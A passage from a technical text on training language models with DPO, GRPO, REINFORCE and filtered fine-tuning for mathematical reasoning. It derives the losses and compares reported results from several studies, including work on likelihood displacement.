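DPO starts from the objective of PPO with a penalty for leaving the reference model. For one prompt, the best policy π maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π.

Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

−β Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))], summed over all responses y.

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), produces such a distribution:

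π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

With rewards of 0 and 1, π* multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β), then rescales all responses so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with three answers, where the correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, a β of 0.5 raises the pass rate from 0.30 to 0.76 and leaves A twice as likely as B. As β approaches zero, π* approaches π₊, the fixed target of filtered fine-tuning.

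Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and since both responses answer the same prompt, log Z(x) cancels. Putting the trained model in place of π* and maximising the probability of the recorded choices gives the loss for one pair,

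L = log(1 + e^(−βm)), where

m = log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. The margin m measures how far the model has widened the gap between them since it started as a copy of the reference model.

### The factor that shrinks

The direction that lowers the loss fastest is

−∇L = βw [∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x)], with w = 1/(1 + e^(βm)).

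The bracket is GRPO's contrast for a group with one correct and one wrong response. The factor w is one half at the start, falls towards zero as the model separates the pair, and rises towards one if the model moves the pair in the wrong order. It falls slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, w is still 0.27 when the preferred response has become 22,000 times as likely relative to the other as it was at the start. At β = 0.5, w would be 0.007 by then. (A factor of 22,000 is less extreme than it sounds, because in a pair of 200-token responses it amounts to a change of 5% per token.)

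Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate. Without w, the program maximises log π_θ(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x) on fixed pairs, which can grow indefinitely as the wrong response becomes less likely. Stale wrong answers are dangerous in REINFORCE for the same reason. TOPR solves the problem by shrinking the push on a wrong response as its probability falls. DPO's factor depends on the gap instead, so a wrong response that has become very unlikely is still pushed down strongly if the correct response has become unlikely too.

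### Pairs from a verifier

A verifier can replace the human judge. The program samples several responses to a prompt, marks them, and pairs correct ones with wrong ones. The pencil problem yields 15 such pairs. One pair consists of responses 1 and 8, which match until the final subtraction, so most of the difference between their gradients comes from the last few tokens. Response 7, whose two mistakes cancel out, is the preferred response in five pairs.

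A prompt yields no pair if all its responses are correct or all are wrong, so DPO skips the same prompts as GRPO.

However, a verifier's marks do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model predicts that the correct response wins 73% of comparisons, but with a deterministic verifier it wins every time. If 27% of the pairs were reversed, the loss would be lowest at m = 1/β, the margin under π*, but with no reversed pairs it keeps falling as m grows. A larger β then makes the updates shrink sooner, but no value of β sets a distance from the reference model at which training should stop. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that, for preferences and sampling distributions in general, DPO's best policy usually has no explicit formula, only an equation it must satisfy.

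### The link to the log-odds

At the first step, the current model equals the reference model, so m = 0 and w = ½ for every pair. Suppose the pairs are also fresh, with y⁺ drawn from the model's correct responses and y⁻ from its wrong ones, each as often as the model writes them. As in the derivation for GRPO, the average gradient of the log-probability is then ∇ρ/ρ for the correct responses and −∇ρ/(1 − ρ) for the wrong ones. The expected update for a prompt that yields a pair is

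(β/2) [∇ρ/ρ + ∇ρ/(1 − ρ)] = (β/2) ∇ρ/[ρ(1 − ρ)] = (β/2) ∇ log[ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The first step of DPO is therefore gradient ascent on the log-odds of the pass rate, the function that Davis and Recht obtained by dividing advantages by the variance. In the three-answer example, A is preferred to C in two thirds of the pairs, and B is preferred to C in the other third. Without the constant β/2, the average gradient is 0.667 for A's logit, 0.333 for B's and −1 for C's, which equals the policy gradient (0.14, 0.07, −0.21) divided by 0.21.

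This calculation assumes that the prompt has yielded a pair. If the program samples only two responses and uses them when exactly one is correct, a pair arises with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ). Multiplying the expected update by this probability cancels the denominator and leaves β∇ρ, the plain policy gradient.

The same cancellation happens if the program draws a larger group and keeps every pair of one correct and one wrong response. In the pencil problem, each correct response is in five pairs and each wrong one is in three, so their total weights are in the ratio 5 to −3. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards gives 0.625 and −0.375, which are in the same ratio. DPO's first step on all pairs is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as a step of REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline, or of Dr. GRPO before the clip takes effect.

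Keeping one random pair per prompt changes the objective. The multiplier on ∇ρ becomes proportional to the chance of a mixed group divided by ρ(1 − ρ). The table shows this multiplier relative to its value at a pass rate of 0.5.

| How the program forms pairs | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, used if they disagree | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eight responses, all pairs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
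| Eight responses, one random pair | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sampling until a pair exists | 25.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

### Old pairs and repeated passes

In the original recipe, the program samples all its pairs from the reference model before training, then makes many updates while keeping that reference fixed. The link to the log-odds is exact only for the first update. After that, the pairs no longer reflect how often the current model writes each response, and w differs from pair to pair. If another model wrote the pairs, the link doesn't hold even for the first update. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, which brings the reference closer to the model that wrote the pairs.

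In the three-answer example, suppose the program takes many small DPO steps on a fixed set of pairs with β = 0.1. When the pass rate reaches 99%, A is about six times as likely as B. At the same pass rate, A is twice as likely under filtered fine-tuning on a fixed batch and 14 times as likely under the policy gradient with fresh samples. With further DPO steps, the ratio keeps rising toward about 2,000 to 1, because A is in twice as many pairs as B and the loss never reaches a minimum that would stop the drift. The policy π*, from which the DPO loss is derived, would keep the ratio at 2 to 1.

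Iterative DPO, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, addresses the problem of old pairs by using intermediate versions of the model to write new responses, labeling them and training on the new pairs. To restore the link, a program would also have to reset the reference model to the current model in every round. The reference usually remains the initial model, so w already differs between pairs when a new round starts.

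### When the correct answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so it can fall even as both become less likely. Suppose a correct and a wrong response both start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the correct one to −110 and the wrong one to −150. At β = 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, although the model now writes the correct response about 22,000 times less often.

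*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper considers it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Displacement cannot happen when every answer has its own logit, because a small step on a pair then raises the logit of y⁺, lowers that of y⁻ and leaves the others unchanged. In a real network, a token's logit is the dot product of two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the token, so a step that changes the first vector changes the logits of all tokens.

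The effect appears in a small constructed example where "No" is the preferred answer, "Never" is the rejected answer, and "Yes" is the only other token. Training changes only the vector for the text, by half the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", which is (−0.5, 0.5).

| Token | Token vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.51 |
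| Never | (3, 0) | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | +1.5 | 0.47 |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now 22 times as likely, which lowers the loss. But the two words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes what they have in common and leaves a direction that favours "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They first fine-tuned each model on preferred one-word answers to whether it agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The figures here are averages over ten prompts, taken when the preferred answer's probability was at its lowest during training. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of "Yes" gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to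 0.39, while "No" and "Never" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved mostly to other spellings of "yes".

These results are consistent with the link to the log-odds, which concerns an average over all fresh pairs. If "Yes" counts as wrong in the constructed example, fresh sampling pairs "No" with "Yes" as often as with "Never", and the average first step raises the probability of "No". Training on a single pair, or on a selection that leaves out common wrong answers, is not guaranteed to raise the probability of the correct answer.

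The effect was also large in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had chosen between them. A program that only pairs correct responses with wrong ones would have dropped those prompts. Dropping them removes one source of displacement, but a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem can still be very similar, as responses 1 and 8 are.

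To find the harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the internal vectors that the network produces along each response. Their score, CHES, is the dot product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, and it is higher for pairs that the network represents as more similar. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred responses' probability, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these falls. High-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, which suggests that in mathematics, pairs with a long failed attempt are worth inspecting. The experiments covered opinions, chat and refusals, so they don't show how large the effect is on checked solutions.

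### Adding the filtered fine-tuning loss

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applies DPO to reasoning in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model writes reasoning and answers for the training prompts, and the program checks the answers and selects pairs. The next model then trains on DPO's loss plus the filtered fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct response, −log π_θ(y⁺|x). The paper reports better results than supervised fine-tuning or standard DPO.

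If the added term has weight α, the correct response gets a weight of βw + α, while the wrong one keeps −βw. As the pair separates, w shrinks and the method turns into filtered fine-tuning on the correct responses. In the example with "No" and "Never", per unit of step size, a small DPO step lowers the log-probability of "No" by 0.2βw and the added term raises it by 0.1α. The probability of "No" therefore rises only if α is more than 2βw, which is 0.1 at the first step with β = 0.1.

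In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusals more. The supervised term counteracts harmful pairs, while filtering removes them.

### GRPO with two responses

If DPO can learn from one pair, GRPO may not need groups of eight or sixteen. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two responses per prompt. When one response is correct and the other is wrong, the first step is half the difference between their gradients. This is the same direction as DPO's, except that GRPO divides by response length. Wu, Ma and colleagues also prove that a response with reward r has an expected advantage of r − ρ, where ρ is the pass rate, as in the ordinary policy gradient. With pairs, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change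 the objective, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation. GRPO with two responses therefore maximizes the pass rate itself, while larger groups move its objective towards the arcsine function.

The paper's subtitle, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", claims more than this. Its proof shows that both methods have a contrastive loss, defined as any loss that raises the likelihood of preferred responses and lowers that of others, with arbitrary coefficients. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 also fits this definition. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves more precisely that unclipped GRPO with 0/1 rewards and DPO follow the same pairwise differences up to positive weights. But the methods differ mainly in these weights, which determine which prompts count and when a pair stops affecting the update. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive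 Perspective* (2026) adds that GRPO's objective measures the gap between correct and wrong responses in averages of clipped probability ratios, so improving it need not make correct responses more likely than wrong ones. DPO's loss instead compares the likelihoods of whole responses, relative to the reference model.

The experiment trained three small models for ten passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems from MATH or the DAPO training set. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 responses per test problem.

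| Model and training problems | Before training | Two responses | Sixteen responses | Hours with two | Hours with sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
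| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu, Ma and colleagues report that two responses achieved 98.1% of the performance of sixteen, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the time. The 98.1% includes what the models could already do before training. Two responses achieved about 94% of the average improvement from sixteen, which is still a good result for an eighth of the sampling. Sixteen responses scored higher in four of the five comparisons.

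The two-response runs differed in more than group size. They used 256 prompts per update instead of 32, to keep the number of responses per update at 512. They therefore made an eighth as many updates, with a learning rate eight times as high. The results support the combination of small groups, many prompts per update and a high learning rate, but they can't isolate the effect of group size.

On hard prompts, small groups often contain no correct answer. A pair is usable if one answer is correct and the other is wrong. At a pass rate of 0.5, half of all pairs are usable, but at 0.1 only 18% are, and at 0.01 only 2%. Wu, Ma and colleagues reply that visiting a prompt eight times with two responses each is at least as likely to find a correct answer as visiting it once with sixteen, provided the model doesn't get worse between visits. The other response in the pair also has to be wrong, but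 at low pass rates it nearly always is. At a constant pass rate of 0.1, eight pairs include a usable one 80% of the time, and one group of sixteen is usable 81% of the time.

That argument assumes that small and large groups get the same total number of responses, but in the main experiment they did not. Over ten passes, each prompt got 20 responses in the small groups and 160 in the large ones. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.01 would have an 18% chance of yielding at least one usable contrast in the small groups and an 80% chance in the large ones. Results on AIME 2025, the hardest of the benchmarks, are mixed. The share of problems that the DeepSeek model solved at least once in 32 attempts was 47% after training with two responses and 56% with sixteen, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH did better with two responses (39%) than with sixteen (34%). With only 30 problems, neither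 difference is strong evidence.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends two responses per prompt for pass rates between 30% and 70%, where at least 42% of pairs have one correct and one incorrect answer, and larger groups for hard problems. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) also argues against a uniform budget, since eight responses can be too few for a hard prompt and more than an easy one needs. Wu, Ma and colleagues also tried drawing new samples to replace pairs in which both answers were correct or both were incorrect, as DAPO does with uninformative groups. In a longer run on MATH, this version did better than groups of sixteen in less time.

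## What experiments comparing the methods have found

In theory, filtered fine-tuning, REINFORCE and GRPO differ mainly in how they weight prompts, how noisy their updates are and what happens when a program reuses a batch. Several teams have trained the same model with more than one of these methods to see how much these differences matter. Their results disagree, probably in part because some programs sampled new responses more often than others.

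### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with expert iteration, its name for repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round of expert iteration, the latest model wrote 96 responses per question. The program discarded wrong responses and duplicates, then fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the rest. PPO drew four responses per question and made four passes over each batch of 1,024. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a second set of word problems, with the smaller model first.

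| Task and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on human solutions | 41% / 48% | 48% / 53% | 44% / 51% |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 5% / 3% | 31% / 40% | 32% / 41% |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 6% / 5% | 58% / 69% | 44% / 51% |

So PPO's value model, clipping and use of failed responses gave it no clear advantage on these tasks. The comparison can't isolate the effect of any of the three, because the procedures also differed in other ways. In the runs that began from human solutions, expert iteration used about ten times as many responses as PPO, although both took about a day. When Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration to four responses per question, it needed about as many responses as PPO on GSM8K and scored a few percentage points lower than with 96 per question.

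In one side experiment, PPO trained on only the highest-scoring responses to each question, which made its data more like that of expert iteration. Most of the settings tried lowered its accuracy, which suggests that PPO benefited from training on its failed responses too.

### New responses at every iteration

Xiong and colleagues ran filtered fine-tuning under conditions much closer to those of reinforcement learning. At every iteration, the current model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems, drawn from a pool of about 860,000. They tested plain filtered fine-tuning and a version with PPO's probability ratio and clip, which they call RAFT++. They averaged the scores over three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per test problem.

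| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning with ratio and clip | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | – |

The ratio and clip affect only the later steps on a batch, and they added 3.8 points on the Qwen model. Without the clip, the ratio gave a lower training reward than plain filtered fine-tuning. GRPO differs from the clipped version in using wrong responses and in normalising rewards within each group. These two differences together added 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Each method has a single score, with no measure of variation between runs, so such small gaps show only that the two methods perform similarly. The DPO result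 is harder to interpret because it came from a different codebase.

The methods differed more during training than in their final scores. Clipped filtered fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Entropy had fallen much faster under filtered fine-tuning. Entropy is the average of −log p over the model's choices, and it measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one between tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. A model with low entropy writes similar responses each time, so it rarely finds a new correct one. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clip limit to 1.28, as DAPO does, filtered fine-tuning on the Llama model kept more entropy and reached a higher training reward. At least part of the slowdown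 therefore came from the clip, not from leaving wrong responses out of training.

### Are prompts with no correct response harmful?

GRPO beat plain REINFORCE by 2.4 points on the Qwen model and 4.2 on the Llama model. To explain the gap, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one piece at a time on the Llama model and compared the training rewards. Dropping prompts whose four responses were all wrong helped most, while dropping prompts whose responses were all correct did little. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once both kinds of prompt were gone. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores prompts with no correct response. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, is REINFORCE with the all-wrong and all-correct prompts removed. It matched GRPO while moving less far from the initial model.

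Such prompts could do harm because a wrong response gives little information about what should replace it. At a pass rate of 0.1, all four responses to a prompt are wrong 66% of the time, and the update from that prompt then only makes wrong responses less likely, which is a noisy training signal.

However, one of their variants, which subtracts the group's mean reward, doesn't fit this explanation. It also gives every response in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, yet it did not improve the training reward and moved the model further from its starting point. GRPO differs from this variant only in also dividing by the standard deviation, which supposedly matters little. The experiment is good evidence that plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 benefits from dropping all-wrong prompts, but weaker evidence that this explains GRPO's lead.

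### Equal weights for correct and wrong responses

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni and colleagues tested whether GRPO's group-based weights matter. They sampled from the current model throughout and compared GRPO with supervised updates on correct responses only, on wrong responses only (with the sign reversed), and on both with equal weights. They used GSM8K and Countdown, a task where the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target.

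| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Correct responses only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong responses only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Both, equal weights | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

Equal weights came within two points of GRPO in three of the four columns. With about 1,000 test problems per task, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the 5.5-point difference on Countdown stands out. Equal weights also came close to GRPO on two larger models, scoring 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% on DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5% against 92.1% on Qwen3-8B. These results strongly support the claim that the exact weights matter little on GSM8K.

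Training on wrong responses as well as correct ones raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points on all four models for which the paper reports both versions. On Countdown, it raised accuracy by 12 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but lowered it by 6 points for the smaller Qwen model and by 2 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct also starts at 0.07% on GSM8K, even though it was built for mathematics. This looks like a failure to give answers in the expected form, so much of the gain may come from learning that form.

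### Responses drawn once

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap between GRPO and filtered fine-tuning. In the synthetic task, the model had to apply a chain of filters and transformations to a range of integers and give a result such as the count or the median. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and the success criterion before the first training run. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

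For filtered fine-tuning, the untrained model generated 192 responses to each problem in a single round and was then trained for several passes on all the distinct correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight new responses to each of eight problems. The main comparison used 73 curated problems that the untrained model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

| Training | Test, greedy | Test, sampled | Pass@64 | GSM8K |
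|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one draw | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% | 92.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| GRPO, format reward | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% | 85.0% |

GRPO led filtered fine-tuning by 10.9 points in greedy accuracy (95% interval 6.7 to 15.1), and it led in all three pairs of runs. Poor tuning of filtered fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because that method used the best of nine configurations, while GRPO used a single recipe. GRPO did have more responses to learn from, 19,200 against 14,016. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry added two comparisons with equal numbers of responses, and GRPO still led by 8.4 points on 100 easy problems and by 9.2 on 100 problems of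 mixed difficulty. It also reached the length limit more often, which counted as a failure. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points if every response cut off by the limit were counted as correct for filtered fine-tuning and wrong for GRPO.

GRPO's lead is partly due to a weak baseline, since one round of filtered fine-tuning did not improve greedy accuracy. Chaudhry's program kept every correct response, so easy problems dominated the data. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. Most of GRPO's gain was on hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29%, the filtered runs 23% to 30% and the GRPO runs 41% to 58%. Unlike keeping every correct response, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives hard prompts extra weight. Capping the number of responses per problem might narrow the gap,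 but Chaudhry did not test this.

The study also tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from its implicit choice of prompts. If so, limiting filtered fine-tuning to problems with mixed results should have recovered most of the lead. But training on these 73 curated problems gave a score 2.7 points lower than training on the full mixed set. This is unsurprising given the formulas, because a prompt with no correct response adds nothing to filtered fine-tuning anyway. Curation also removed useful data, since it excluded 20 hard problems that the model had failed all eight times, and at least 15 of these had a correct response among the 192.

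The control runs used the GRPO recipe on the mixed problems but changed the reward, with one run per reward. A coin-flip reward made the model much worse. A reward for stating any final answer within the length limit lowered greedy accuracy but raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any filtered run did. On GSM8K, it did as well as GRPO with the correctness reward. The gains in sampled accuracy and on GSM8K could therefore come entirely from learning to finish with a clear answer. Only the gain in greedy accuracy on the trained task clearly required a reward for correctness. An audit can use control rewards in the same way to check which gains depend on rewarding correctness.

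### Why the two studies disagree

Xiong and colleagues trained their filtered model on new responses sampled at every iteration from a pool of 860,000 problems. Chaudhry sampled responses to at most 100 problems once and trained on them for several passes, which makes memorisation more likely. The run with three rounds was closer to Xiong and colleagues' setup and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30% of the gap. That share is uncertain because the run also took more training steps, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

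The other 7.7 points combine the effects of several differences. GRPO learned from failures, compared responses within a group, sampled new responses 300 times instead of three, and used five times the learning rate and more responses. LoRA and the synthetic task may also matter, since Xiong and colleagues tested neither. To separate these causes, one could run filtered fine-tuning on Chaudhry's task with new responses at every step and GRPO's learning rate. If that closed the gap, the wrong responses would have added little.

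Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, provide indirect evidence that the source of the responses matters more than the loss. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then trained it with GRPO on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then had this model solve 1,000 of its training puzzles and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the solutions. The copy matched the GRPO-trained model without any reinforcement learning of its own. Another copy, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same puzzles, did much worse.

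Supervised training on good responses can therefore reproduce the result of reinforcement learning, at least on these puzzles. It doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because the responses came from a model already trained with GRPO. But the finding suggests that Chaudhry's filtered model was limited by the responses the untrained model could write, and that raising the probability of correct responses is enough once the right ones are available.

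### Training on wrong responses alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the reward separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight new responses per problem in each batch, and updated it on either the correct responses alone or the wrong ones alone. The table shows pass@k on the MATH test set.

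| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 83.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 96.7% |

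The model trained only on wrong responses scored within a point of GRPO with one attempt per problem and beat it with many. Training only on correct responses did nearly as well on the first attempt, but the model could no longer solve some problems that the untrained model could solve in 256 attempts. Entropy fell quickly with correct responses only, stayed near its initial level with wrong responses only, and ended between the two with GRPO and PPO.

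This result looks odd mathematically, because freshly sampled correct and wrong responses give the same update on average. Apart from a constant factor, three of the runs in the table are REINFORCE with different fixed baselines: 0 for correct responses only, 1 for wrong responses only, and 0.91 for the weighted version. The differences must therefore come from noise, the clip and length scaling, or the several steps the program took on each batch.

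Random drift is one plausible cause. When a model solves a problem every time, the gradient of its pass rate is zero, but training on correct responses still raises the probability of whichever solutions happened to be sampled. These changes cancel on average, but they accumulate as a random walk, and the model can gradually lose solutions that are just as good. Training on wrong responses makes no update on such a problem because there are none to train on, which Zhu and colleagues list among the method's strengths. In their runs, the model trained on correct responses had the highest share of fully solved training problems, so it had the most opportunity to drift.

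Training on wrong responses alone works only when the model already gives correct ones a reasonable probability. Penalising a token raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.399. A small penalty on the more likely wrong answer then moves more than 99.9% of the freed probability to the other wrong answer. This could explain the scores of zero on Countdown in *RL in Name Only?*, where the untrained models solved almost nothing. The smaller Qwen model also started near zero on GSM8K, yet reached 55.3% from wrong responses alone. If it started low because it formatted its answers badly, correct solutions were already likely and training only had to fix the format.

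Zhu and colleagues trained their second model, Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off. With that mode on, the model solves 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. Training on wrong responses alone raised its score with the mode off to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while training on correct responses alone brought no improvement.

### When pass@k falls

Training on correct responses doesn't always reduce pass@k. Havrilla and colleagues' expert iteration raised the smaller Llama 2 model's pass@96 on GSM8K from 72% to 80%. Some of that gain only reversed an earlier drop, since the same model had reached 76% halfway through its training on human solutions, before further passes reduced the variety of its responses. Costello and colleagues' filtered fine-tuning also raised pass@20 on the smaller Gemma model.

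Both of those procedures limited repetition by removing duplicates or keeping one response per problem. Zhu and colleagues kept every correct response and sampled from the updated model each time, which lets the more common solutions displace the others, as in the example with three answers. The models also differed. Llama 2 and Gemma started with much lower scores, and part of their gain in pass@k may come from learning to present an answer properly.

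In Chaudhry's study, no method raised pass@64 above the untrained model's 98%. That score left little room for improvement on only 100 problems, and the falls of one to four points are within the uncertainty. GRPO made the model more reliable, so that it solved in one attempt problems it could already solve in 64.

### Which wrong responses are useful

GRPO gives every wrong response in a group the same weight, but some are more informative than others. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced training more than implausible ones. Training on correct answers alone hardly lowered the probability of the plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. It uses a reversed form of GRPO to train a separate model to write wrong responses with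 plausible-looking reasoning, then uses those responses as training data.

By this reasoning, a model should learn more from response 8 in the pencil problem, which went wrong only in the last subtraction, than from response 6. But penalizing the whole of response 8 also penalizes its correct multiplication. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) tested how much a model can learn by imitating such responses, fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses that all had wrong final answers. The model improved substantially and ended only 5% to 10% below one trained on correct responses to the same prompts. Xiong and colleagues also suspect that judging responses only by their final answers is too coarse to make good use of failures.

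In these studies, adding wrong responses to freshly sampled correct ones raised accuracy on a single attempt at a mathematics problem by between 0.2 and about 6 points. The benefit at many attempts was larger, with pass@256 on MATH about four points higher under GRPO than with correct responses alone. Using the wrong responses requires no extra sampling, because the model has already written them. They are most useful when training continues for a long time on problems that the model can often solve, because they slow the loss of variety in its responses. When the model almost never succeeds, they give it little direction, and a developer gains more from easier problems or from more attempts at the hard ones.

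## What errors in the reward do to each method

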